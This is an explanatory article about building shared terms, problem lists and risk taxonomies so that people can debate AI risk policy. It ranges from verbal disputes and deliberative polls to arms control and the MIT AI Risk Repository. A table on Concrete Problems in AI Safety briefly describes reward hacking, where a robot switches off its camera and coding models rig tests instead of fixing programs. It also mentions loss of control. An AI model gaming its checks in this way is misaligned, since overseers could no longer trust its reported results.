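# Shared frames of reference for public understanding of AI risk before policy debate

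## What a shared frame of reference is

In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a shared frame of reference is a set of terms, problems and background facts that people on different sides recognise and can use to state their disagreement. Some people who worry about those risks have organised lectures, invitation-only meetings, summits and citizens' assemblies whose first aim was to supply such a frame, leaving the choice between policies for later. They reason that people cannot usefully argue over what to do until they have settled what they are talking about.

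For Appraise's *AI Safety* (2024), published on the eve of the second international AI safety summit, policy communications specialists interviewed people from Parliament, business, academia, civil society and the media. All of them wanted some kind of action, but some conversations were technical and others philosophical, and the report called for "a common frame of reference". The lack of one had already hampered a New York City task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), its members could not agree on what the phrase covered, and one city agency argued that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should come under oversight.

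### Vocabulary, problems and background

The vocabulary has to begin with "AI" itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington notes that none of the "AI bills" in one legislative session covered everything that people commonly call AI, so a voter who hears that a bill regulates AI learns little about what it would do. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, finds no consistent definition of "AI safety" across research and regulation, and points out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to nuclear threats. Even the meaning of "risk" varies between official texts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observes that the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST define the word differently, though both build on it.

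Some terms come up at almost every meeting on AI risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count even if everyone survived it. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Coleman and colleagues instead define it as designing systems to encode human values. The two definitions can conflict, since a system that helps its user commit fraud does what the user intends but violates most people's values. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The systems it covers change every few months, so a law about frontier models needs a further test to identify them, such as the amount of computation used in training.

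A list of problems lets speakers point to the one that worries them and distinguish it from other people's concerns. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built a database and classification of AI risks and gave the lack of shared understanding as their starting point. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, describes the confusion that arises without such a list: discussions of AI safety range from catastrophe to bias, inequality and privacy, and people with different concerns mix up the categories or misread one another. He advises organisers to split the subject into distinct topics and give each its own panel. A list of problems need not rank them, so people who would rank them very differently can use the same one.

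Background facts include what current systems can do, how companies test them, and which laws already apply. Where there isn't enough evidence, people can use scenarios instead, which are short, step-by-step accounts of how a harm might happen. Two people with very different views of how likely a scenario is can still go through it together and find the step where one of them stops believing it.

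### False agreement and false disagreement

Suppose two legislators, Ruth and Omar, sit on a budget committee. Ruth proposes ten million dollars for AI safety, and Omar seconds the motion. Ruth means research on whether very capable systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Omar is thinking of a hospital program that misreads scans and cars that brake for shadows. The motion passes without either realizing that they mean different things. Months later, an official asks them which laboratories should get the money, and each suspects the other of breaking a promise.

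The committee then turns to regulation. Omar proposes a "product safety check" for large AI models. Ruth finds the phrase trivial and speaks against him, proposing a "pre-deployment evaluation" instead. Both written proposals require the developer, before release, to let an outside tester examine the model and to publish the results. This time the disagreement is false, since Omar and Ruth want the same rule, but the rule fails for lack of Ruth's vote.

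The philosopher David Chalmers covers both mistakes in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He also recognises mere verbal agreement, in which people assent to the same sentence because they understand a key term in it differently. To test whether a dispute is verbal, he proposes that the parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, they can argue about that. Otherwise the dispute was about the word, except in rare cases where the language has no other way to state the issue.

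If Ruth and Omar stop using the terms "product safety check" and "pre-deployment evaluation", they have nothing left to argue about. Without the term "AI safety", however, they soon discover that they want to fund different laboratories. Most real disputes about AI are probably mixed, or what Chalmers calls partly verbal. Ruth and Omar may also disagree about how likely a loss of control is, which a glossary can't settle.

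*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to expect that neither of them would notice. The researchers asked 1,799 people online to judge similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged American politicians. When asked the same question twice, participants repeated their answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Yet two people picked at random agreed on only about half of the judgements. The researchers then grouped participants by their pattern of answers, and estimated the chance that two random people share a concept at 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. Participants mostly expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

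"Penguin" is not a policy term, and people with different ideas of a penguin can still talk about penguins perfectly well. The overconfidence is the relevant result for Ruth and Omar, because people who assume that others share their meaning have no reason to ask.

People who agree on terms can still disagree about facts, values and policy. Ruth and Omar could adopt the same definition of existential risk but disagree about whether AI poses one, which is a question of fact. If they agreed on that, they could still weigh future generations differently against patients in hospital today, which is a question of value. And people who agree on both facts and values can disagree about whether a licensing law would do any good. Political theorists use the term meta-consensus when people agree on which issues, values and options are at stake but not on which option is best. A shared frame is unlikely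 to produce more agreement than that.

Chalmers notes that when a law or contract depends on what a word means, the question of its meaning has serious practical consequences. This was true for the New York agency that complained about spreadsheets, because the definition would help decide whose software came under oversight.

### Common ground and framing

The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term "common ground" into the study of conversation in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Acceptance is weaker than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, perhaps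 only because the discussion needs it. A sceptic can therefore accept, for the length of a discussion, that a company has lost control of one of its systems, and talk through what would follow. Stalnaker would call the budget committee's context defective, meaning that the participants' beliefs about their common ground are not all correct. He points out that a defective context may go unnoticed.

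Nobody can check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ten people would have to keep track of more than 11,000 propositions even if they stopped after four steps. A more plausible account, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, requires only a shared basis, meaning an event or object that indicates to everyone both the fact and that the others have the same evidence. A glossary that the chair reads aloud at the start of a meeting is a much better basis than the same glossary in an email that half the participants may not have opened.

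The psychologist Herbert Clark added an account of how people repair misunderstandings in conversation. They query a phrase, nod or correct one another until they have understood "well enough for current purposes", a process he calls grounding. Newspapers, broadcasters and anyone who publishes a list of risks or lectures to an audience that asks no questions get no such feedback, so they have to guess what their audience already shares.

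Framing is different from a shared frame of reference. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists who used it presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A text may perform only some of these functions, and its omissions can guide readers as much as its content.

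*The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that the term "AI safety" presupposes that the technology itself can be unsafe. It recommends "responsible AI", which places responsibility on the people who build and use applications, and it dismisses much of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as time wasted on science fiction. Someone who fears that a system might act against its makers' wishes would reply that changing the term excludes this risk without arguing against it. Such a choice has greater consequences over time. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, remarks that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood. Every shared frame of reference involves some framing, because somebody chose the terms and the problems, and experiments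 on how wording shifts opinion suggest that the choice matters.

A shared frame differs from a persuasive message in that an opponent can use it too. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives advice on persuasion. It advises supporters to avoid hyperbole, to start from incidents that have already happened, such as deepfake frauds, and to treat the move from there to far more capable systems with higher stakes as "a small step". That advice is sensible and fairly honest, but sceptics often dispute the small step. A shared frame would present it as an open question and include the words sceptics need to explain why they don't accept it. The distinction is not sharp, since an organisation may offer fair definitions because it expects informed people to end up agreeing with it.

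### What "before policy debate" can mean

In its plainest sense, "before" means earlier in time, so people learn the terms first and argue about laws afterwards. It is too late for that with AI as a whole. The United States issued an executive order in 2023 and the European Union has its AI Act, and officials wrote both without waiting for agreed definitions. The sequence is still possible for a narrower question that no legislature has taken up, or for an audience that has not yet chosen sides.

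"Before" can also mean earlier in the same meeting, with definitions in the morning and proposals in the afternoon. This is easy to arrange, and the people who settle the terms then use them. But they arrive with proposals in mind, so they may argue for definitions that favor those proposals.

A third possibility is separation by institutional rule. A government can appoint scientists to state what the evidence shows and forbid them to recommend policies. Timing hardly matters here, since legislators may be debating bills while the scientists work.

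Appraise's report shows how hard it is to follow any strict order. Appraise insists that "you cannot offer a policy answer to a philosophical question", but concedes that discussion of regulation has to continue in the meantime.

### How to judge an effort

Anyone assessing a lecture, meeting or report of this kind can ask whether people came to use the terms, whether they understood more, and whether the later debate improved.

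Use of the terms is the easiest to check, since a researcher can count words in transcripts, news stories and laws, but it is weak evidence of a shared frame. "AI safety" has spread to summits, institutes and an executive order, yet Coleman and colleagues find no settled meaning for it. The more widely people use such a term, the more often they can seem to agree while meaning different things.

One test of whether people have understood an explanation is whether they can repeat its main ideas correctly and name specific policies that are on offer. This test comes from *How can AI safety concepts be made more accessible*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. A stricter version would require people to restate the view of someone they disagree with, and would be given both before and after the event to show what they already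 knew.

Improving the later policy debate is the purpose of a shared frame, and that improvement is the hardest effect to establish. Signs of it would include fewer disputes that dissolve under Chalmers's test and opponents who describe their disagreement in the same way. To attribute either to the frame, a researcher would need to compare the debate with a similar one among people who never had the frame.

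Opinion polls don't answer any of these questions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another essay on the same forum, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Ruth and Omar would both be in that 80%.

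## How common terms and an agreed list of problems can help a later argument

If people use key terms the same way, and each knows that the others do, they can stop checking what a speaker means and discuss their disagreements. If they also agree on which considerations matter, they can find out whether they are divided over a fact, a value or a choice between options. An official who later has to write a bill in a hurry can then start from a statement of the problem that people on several sides have already debated.

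Any step in this chain can fail, and the evidence for the steps is uneven. Stalnaker and Clark's work on conversation bears mostly on the first steps. Polls whose participants spent a weekend discussing an issue provide some measurements for the middle steps. The evidence for the effect on governments is historical, so nobody can test what would have happened without the shared frame.

### Finding where people disagree

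Many theorists of democracy have treated consensus as the goal of public discussion. Critics such as Iris Marion Young replied that appeals to unity and the common good tend to favour the powerful, because everyone else has to set aside their particular concerns to take part. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, try to keep both consensus and disagreement by placing them at different levels. People can still disagree about values, beliefs and preferences, as long as they reach a meta-consensus on at least one of the three.

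| | Full consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Everyone puts the same values first | Everyone grants that the disputed values are legitimate |
| Beliefs | Everyone expects a policy to have the same effects | Everyone grants that the disputed beliefs are credible |
| Preferences | Everyone wants the same policy | Everyone agrees on what the choice is |

Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group, the "Pragmatists", cares most about access for the local community and believes the road provides it, so they want to keep the road open. One opponent might value the forest above access. Another might care about access as much as the Pragmatists do but doubt that the road helps, since tourists use it more than residents. A survey of the residents would help resolve the disagreement about whether the road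 improves access, but not the one about whether access matters more than the forest.

The same sorting would help supporters of a law requiring a licence to train the largest AI models. Some opponents doubt the danger, and others think open research is worth the danger. If nobody has separated the two objections, supporters are quite likely to answer each group with the argument meant for the other.

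Meta-consensus on beliefs is more demanding than it may seem, because people must agree that even beliefs they reject deserve a hearing. Someone who dismisses talk of human extinction as science fiction is refusing to agree to this. Some beliefs may not deserve a hearing. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that even Chantal Mouffe, a theorist who distrusts almost every kind of consensus, rejects differences that imply one group's subordination, so she too needs some rule about what belongs in the debate. Anyone who draws up a list of AI risks also applies such a rule, even if they don't write it down.

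### Texts that people share but read differently

People can also agree to the same text for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies would support the same basic institutions, each from their own point of view. Dryzek and Niemeyer report Jeremy Waldron's objection that Christian followers of Locke, secular Lockeans, Kantians and admirers of John Stuart Mill may all endorse religious toleration but each arrive at a slightly different version of it. The differences appear in hard cases, which is when people need the principle.

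The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer were more hopeful about such differences. In 1989 they published a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, which depended on zoologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators who wanted different things from it. These groups worked together through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which were loose enough for each group to use in its own way but firm enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. One kind was the standard form, on which a trapper could record where and when he had caught an animal without knowing or caring what theory of evolution the record would serve.

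A list of AI risks could work like the museum's forms. An engineer might read the entry on loss of control as a topic for experiments, and an insurer might read it as a liability, but both can still file reports of the same incident under it.

A shared term causes trouble when a joint decision depends on the part that each party reads differently. Ruth and Omar's budget line for "AI safety" worked as a boundary object until somebody had to choose the laboratories. The museum's forms avoided this problem by specifying the details that the zoologists would later rely on. For AI policy, that suggests defining precisely the terms that decide who gets money or has a legal duty, such as the test for a "frontier" model. A preamble can leave "safety" vague without doing much harm.

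### A voting cycle, and one way out of it

Agreement about what is at stake can change the result of a vote even if nobody changes their first choice. Suppose a legislature of ninety-nine members has to choose between a pause on training larger AI models (A), licences for the companies that train them (B) and no new rules (C). Thirty-three members rank the options A, B, C, another thirty-three rank them B, C, A, and the remaining thirty-three rank them C, A, B. Members of the last group would most like no new rules, but they prefer a pause to licences because they think licences would shield the biggest companies from competition, whereas a pause would stop everyone.

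Sixty-six members prefer a pause to licences, sixty-six prefer licences to no new rules, and sixty-six prefer no new rules to a pause. So whatever the legislature adopts, two thirds of its members would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. It gives the chair a great deal of power, because if she puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins.

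Now suppose that the members spend a week on definitions and come to see the options as points on a scale of strictness, with a pause at one end, no new rules at the other and licences in between. The last group still prefers no new rules, but it now ranks licences second and a pause last, because licences are closer to its first choice on the scale. Licences now beat both a pause and no new rules by sixty-six votes to thirty-three, even though each option is still the first choice of thirty-three members.

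Political scientists call a person's ranking single-peaked on a scale if the person has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With licences in the middle, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked. The other two put licences last, as the third group did at the start. The economist Duncan Black proved that when every ranking is single-peaked on the same scale and the number of voters is odd, majorities cannot cycle and the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

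List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe how discussion might lead people to settle on a common issue dimension, place the options along it in the same order, and rank them by distance from their favourite. In their electricity example, participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still, so they come to place the options on a scale that trades cost against the environment. The same pattern can arise with much less thought if people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with.

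This demands a lot of people who care about more than one thing. The third group in the invented legislature based its original ranking on competition, which the scale of strictness leaves out. Suppose the members had instead agreed to order the options by how much each protects large companies, with no new rules at one end, licences at the other and a pause between them. The third group could then have kept its ranking, but Omar's group would have had to change its own to B, A, C, and the pause would have beaten each rival by sixty-six votes to thirty-three. In this legislature, whichever option is in the middle of the agreed scale wins. An agreed scale prevents the chair from choosing the law by setting the order of the votes, but whoever proposes the scale may gain the same power.

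### What happened in nine deliberative polls

Large groups are hardly ever perfectly single-peaked, so List and colleagues measured how close they come. They find the scale on which the largest number of people have single-peaked rankings, then divide that number by the size of the group. The invented legislature scored 66/99, or two thirds, during its cycle and 1 afterwards. Two thirds is the lowest possible score with three options, as long as nobody ranks two of them equal. The lowest score is one third with four options and 2/15 with five. In simulations with three options, a higher score made it more likely that one option would beat all the others.

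The data came from deliberative polls, a format that organisers have since used for AI. The organisers interview a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups, whose moderators steer them neither toward nor away from agreement, and question panels of competing experts and policymakers. They then answer the original questions again. List and colleagues used nine such polls, with between 132 and 343 participants each. The polls covered thirteen issues in total, and participants ranked three to five options on each issue they were asked about. Six polls for Texas electric utilities asked how to meet the demand for power, and three of these also asked about broader goals such as low cost. The other three polls covered the British monarchy, the 1999 Australian referendum on a republic,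 and airport service and the sharing of property tax between neighbouring towns in New Haven, Connecticut.

The score rose by 0.10 on average. The rise depended heavily on how much attention the issue had already received and how much participants knew about it by the end.

| Prior attention to the issue | Issues | Average score before | Change, everyone | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
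|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Texas electricity policies, New Haven tax sharing | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | Texas electricity goals | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | Monarchy, republic, airport | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The last two columns cover only the ten issues for which the questionnaires tested enough factual knowledge. The starting scores are hard to compare across rows because the lowest possible score falls as the number of options rises. The score rose most on tax sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. The four options there had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

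Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues write that the more participants disagree, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about". In the poll for SWEPCO, a Texas utility, 103 of the 149 people with a recorded first choice first favoured new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, only 65 of 224 did, while 115 preferred conservation and the rest chose other options. First choices had become more scattered, but the share of participants whose rankings fitted a single scale had risen from 41% to 56%.

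That is very close to what the organisers of a shared frame hope for, and it is the best measurement of it so far, but it has weaknesses. Nine of the thirteen issues concern electricity in Texas, so the range of subjects is narrower than it looks. The score has no known sampling distribution, which makes the significance tests rough. Participants who ended up well informed may have differed from the others in ways the questionnaires did not record. The weekend also combined briefing papers, experts and long conversations with strangers, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from common terms.

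An experiment within the New Haven poll at least links the change to the discussions themselves. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax sharing. Each half's score on tax sharing rose largely or entirely in the period when it discussed that subject.

The practical benefit may also be smaller than the theory suggests. On all thirteen issues, one option already beat or tied every rival before the weekend began, so there was no cycle at the top of any group's ranking for the discussions to remove. Several political scientists think such cycles are rare anyway. The stronger argument for a common scale is probably that it makes a debate easier to follow.

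The figures for prominent issues are a reason for organisers to start early. Where the public had already argued at length, a weekend of discussion added nothing overall, and the less informed participants moved further apart. In the Australian poll, the scale that fitted most people's rankings changed over the weekend, but many of the less informed still held rankings that fitted the old one. A new frame can therefore divide a group between those who have absorbed it and those who haven't.

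### How experts' ideas reach governments

Poll participants cannot put their conclusions into law, but political scientists have studied expert networks that do get close to power, which they call epistemic communities. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy in that field. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy enterprise.

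The mechanism begins when a government is too uncertain about a problem to know its own interests. Faced with a threat to the ozone layer, for example, it cannot rely on the usual political rules of thumb, because it does not know what is happening in the stratosphere or what a given measure would do. It turns to people who claim to know, who explain causes and effects and point out which aspects matter, and officials then work out what they want. Some of these experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem can outlast the crisis.

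An epistemic community is narrower than the group a shared frame should serve, because its members agree on values and a policy project, while opponents in a debate do not. The problem statement it gives officials is therefore unlikely to be neutral. Haas acknowledges this when he introduces the case studies, noting that in four of them (trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling and ozone) the experts framed the issue at the outset and so brought about the outcomes they preferred, to the exclusion of others.

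Haas also acknowledges that how far states follow experts still depends strongly on the distribution of power between states. A study by John Ikenberry of the economic settlement after the Second World War suggests that agreement among experts had influence only on issues that were not politically contested. A common understanding can also be wrong. Haas cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive" before 1914 as an example of how shared beliefs can have serious, unintended consequences.

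### Arms control after 1960

Nuclear arms control is the strongest historical case for the whole chain. In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences sponsored a study in Massachusetts where scientists and strategists discussed how enemies who distrusted each other might still cooperate to avoid a nuclear war. The academy's journal, *Daedalus*, devoted its autumn issue to arms control. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which drew on these discussions.

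Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" for any military cooperation between potential enemies that would make war less likely, limit its violence if it came, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. Unlike disarmament, arms control sometimes favored adding weapons. A missile on a submarine is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so its owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Adding such missiles could therefore make both sides safer. The central concept was stability, in which neither side gains by striking first.

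These ideas soon reached the White House. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had written for the *Daedalus* issue, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two missile defence sites. Henry Kissinger, who oversaw the American side of those negotiations, had also written for *Daedalus* in 1960.

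Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared international understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. He argues that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so they formed their expectations from causal theories and abstract models that these experts produced.

The parallel has attracted some people who worry about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *linkpost the emergence of cooperation* recommends Adler's article and likens the scientists and strategists it describes to the forum's own community. A commenter on the forum had already drawn lessons from Adler's work for military AI. Organisers of AI meetings also like to cite the 1975 conference of biologists at Asilomar, but arms control is the better test of shared concepts, because more than a decade of negotiation followed.

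The 1972 limit on missile defence is the best evidence that the concepts helped cause the treaties, and that governments didn't just pick them up because they already wanted treaties. Few governments would think unaided of promising not to defend their own cities. Experts argued that defences would drive the other side to build more missiles to get through them, and might tempt their owner to strike first. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the first part of this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. Kosygin rejected it, but in 1972 his government signed the treaty, which followed the same logic.

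Other facts support the sceptic's view. Talks on a test ban had opened in Geneva in 1958, almost two years before the summer study, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was a major reason for them. By 1972 both governments had ordinary reasons to give up missile defence. It was expensive, many engineers doubted that it would work, and in 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. The Soviet Union also stood to gain from halting a competition in which the Americans had better technology.

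The 1972 agreements put no limit on fitting several warheads to one missile, although this undermined stability because one such missile could threaten several of the enemy's in their silos. The United States was ahead in this technology and wanted to keep its lead. The superpowers seem to have applied the idea of stability only when doing so required little sacrifice.

Haas recommends comparing policymakers in one country over time, and comparing countries that had an active expert community with countries that did not. The first comparison gives Adler some support, because the Soviet position did change. The second is hardly possible with two superpowers that were negotiating with each other. Most plausibly, the experts' concepts did more to shape what the treaties covered than to make the governments want them. That is still a considerable effect, but the case is a favourable one, since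 people study the 1960 meeting because agreements followed it.

### Whether words are the bottleneck

A more practical objection is that policy seldom stalls because definitions are missing. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, question the common advice that researchers should "translate" their findings for policymakers. They examined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up by the standards agency NIST, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, both of which link researchers with government. They conclude that simplified communication is not enough, and that researchers have to build relationships with officials and practitioners and learn to work in a setting where the parties are not on equal terms. They recommend existing mechanisms for bringing researchers into government, which many academics may not know about.

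Two case studies cannot show how much relationships matter compared with terms, and neither body tested what happens when one is missing. But the conclusion fits the history of arms control. The people at the summer study met one another as well as one another's ideas, and some were soon working for the president. An equally clear book by strangers might have had less effect. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention a further reason for doubt, which is the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's point that ethicists who disagree about the foundations of morality often agree on practical cases. If so, legislators could sometimes pass a sensible rule about AI without a common account of the risk behind it. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that those ethicists mostly share a Western liberal tradition, and that people with deeper divisions may not agree so easily.

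The objection is stronger against the hope that a glossary alone will change policy than against the claim that common terms help people who already have access. New York City's task force on automated decision systems could talk to city agencies, but the question of definitions still delayed its work.

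## What such frames look like

People who want to give the debate about AI risk a common frame have written glossaries, lists of research problems, taxonomies of risk, scenarios and single-sentence statements, which suit different audiences. A researcher can plan an experiment from a list of technical problems, but few voters will read one. A sentence that presidents and prime ministers repeat may be too vague to base a decision on.

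### Glossaries and concept reviews

A concept review collects the meanings that people already give to terms, whereas a glossary assigns meanings to them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, gathers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It groups them by whether they describe a system's form, the route developers might take to reach it, its effect on society or a dangerous capability. "Artificial general intelligence" usually describes a form, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. "Transformative AI" describes an effect, so a fairly narrow system would qualify if it changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

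The review does not recommend one term over the others, because people define AI for different purposes. Engineers want to mark out a field of research, social scientists want to trace consequences, and regulators need a test that a court can apply. Two legislators could both consult the review and still mean different things by "frontier AI", but they would know that they had a choice of meanings and that their choice affects what they notice. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function and policymakers by comparison with human performance, which may incline policymakers to think about future threats.

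Official glossaries usually give each term a single meaning. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, published a list of 65 AI terms in 2023, drawing on existing European and American documents, and revised it in 2024. Slattery and colleagues quote the council's roadmap, which called shared terminologies "essential" for the two sides' risk management methods to work together. Officials in Brussels and Washington can use the list to check that they mean the same thing by "trustworthy AI". But it has no legal force, so it cannot override the definitions in the EU's AI Act or American statutes.

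Bad definitions do the most harm once they are in a law. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with a threshold that started at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases like this, in which a legal term stops tracking what lawmakers cared about. The AI Act relies on a similar proxy. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the European Commission can change the number without a new law. Courts may also interpret a term differently from experts, because in many countries they read a statute's words in their ordinary sense.

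### Lists of technical problems

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines. The researchers thought people could discuss accidents more precisely without such extreme cases, and their main example was an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | What became of it |
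|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Researchers proposed measures of a system's "impact" and tested them mostly in small simulated worlds |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | The term is now standard, and developers use it when coding models rig a test instead of fixing the program |
| Scalable oversight | Must learn to keep a lost phone but throw away a sweet wrapper, without asking its owner every time | Work on learning from limited human feedback led to the training method behind ChatGPT |
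| Safe exploration | Tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | OpenAI released test environments in 2019, but language models, which learn mostly from existing text, drew attention away |
| Distributional shift | Learns its job in an office and is dangerous in a factory | A large field with its own benchmarks |

A student could work on any of these problems without having a view on human extinction, and someone who thought the idea of extinction absurd could still agree that the problems were real. This probably helped the list spread among researchers, who have cited the paper thousands of times. The list doesn't cover how much each problem matters or what governments should do about it. It includes only accidents, so it leaves out the misuse of systems that work perfectly.

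Such lists age quickly because their authors have a particular technology in mind. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mostly considered software agents that learn by trial and error. By 2021, two of its six authors had published a new list with two other colleagues, under different headings. Even the surviving terms have changed meaning. In 2016, "scalable oversight" referred to the problem of limited human attention, since an owner cannot watch a robot all day. By 2022, many researchers used it for the much harder problem of supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.

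The lists have also grown. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), Anwar and colleagues published an agenda in 2024 with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions about language models. Hardly anyone outside the field will learn that many questions. Invitation-only meetings have produced lists too, from the research priorities that followed a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico to the Singapore Consensus of 2025.

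*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts problems by why they remain open, and outsiders could use the same categories. Some problems are open because experts disagree, others because advanced AI fits badly with established ways of managing risk, and others because organisations have not done what everyone agrees they should. The paper identifies who is best placed to act on each problem but proposes no solutions. Legislators would benefit from knowing which kind of problem they face, since they can require companies to follow agreed practice but cannot resolve expert disagreement by passing a law.

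### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were dozens of competing lists of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues complain that these lists use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model should not leak personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. In response, the team built the AI Risk Repository, which combines the lists and sorts their entries under two taxonomies.

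The researchers began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. References and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers labelled titles and abstracts, and software used their labels to choose which records to show them next. They stopped after meeting several conditions, such as fifty irrelevant records in a row, and left 9,343 unread. This shortcut nearly made them miss a paper they already knew to be essential, which was several thousand places down the queue until they switched to another model. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public have since suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified.

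Five researchers copied each document's risk categories word for word. To sort the risks, the team tried to fit them into an existing taxonomy, changed it wherever they didn't fit, and repeated this until the taxonomy was stable. They started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for causes, and from a 2022 taxonomy for language models by Weidinger and colleagues for harms. The 2022 taxonomy had no suitable place for failures of system safety, attacks on AI systems or failures of governance.

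The resulting Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by who or what causes it (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these has an "other" option for unclear cases. The Domain Taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
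5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The worries of Ruth and Omar, the legislators who both voted for "AI safety", both fall under domain 7. Ruth's fear of losing control belongs in subdomain 7.1, on AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and Omar's faulty hospital program belongs in 7.3, on lack of capability or robustness. If their budget named only domain 7, they would still mistakenly believe they agreed, but they would notice the difference if it had to name a subdomain.

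The repository has grown from about 770 entries and 43 frameworks in August 2024 to 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks in version 4 (December 2025), the latest update the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists. The same risk can enter the database once for each framework that mentions it, so the total measures how much people have written about AI risks, not how many ways AI can go wrong. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a committee that adopted a single framework as its agenda would probably miss most of what other experts worry about.

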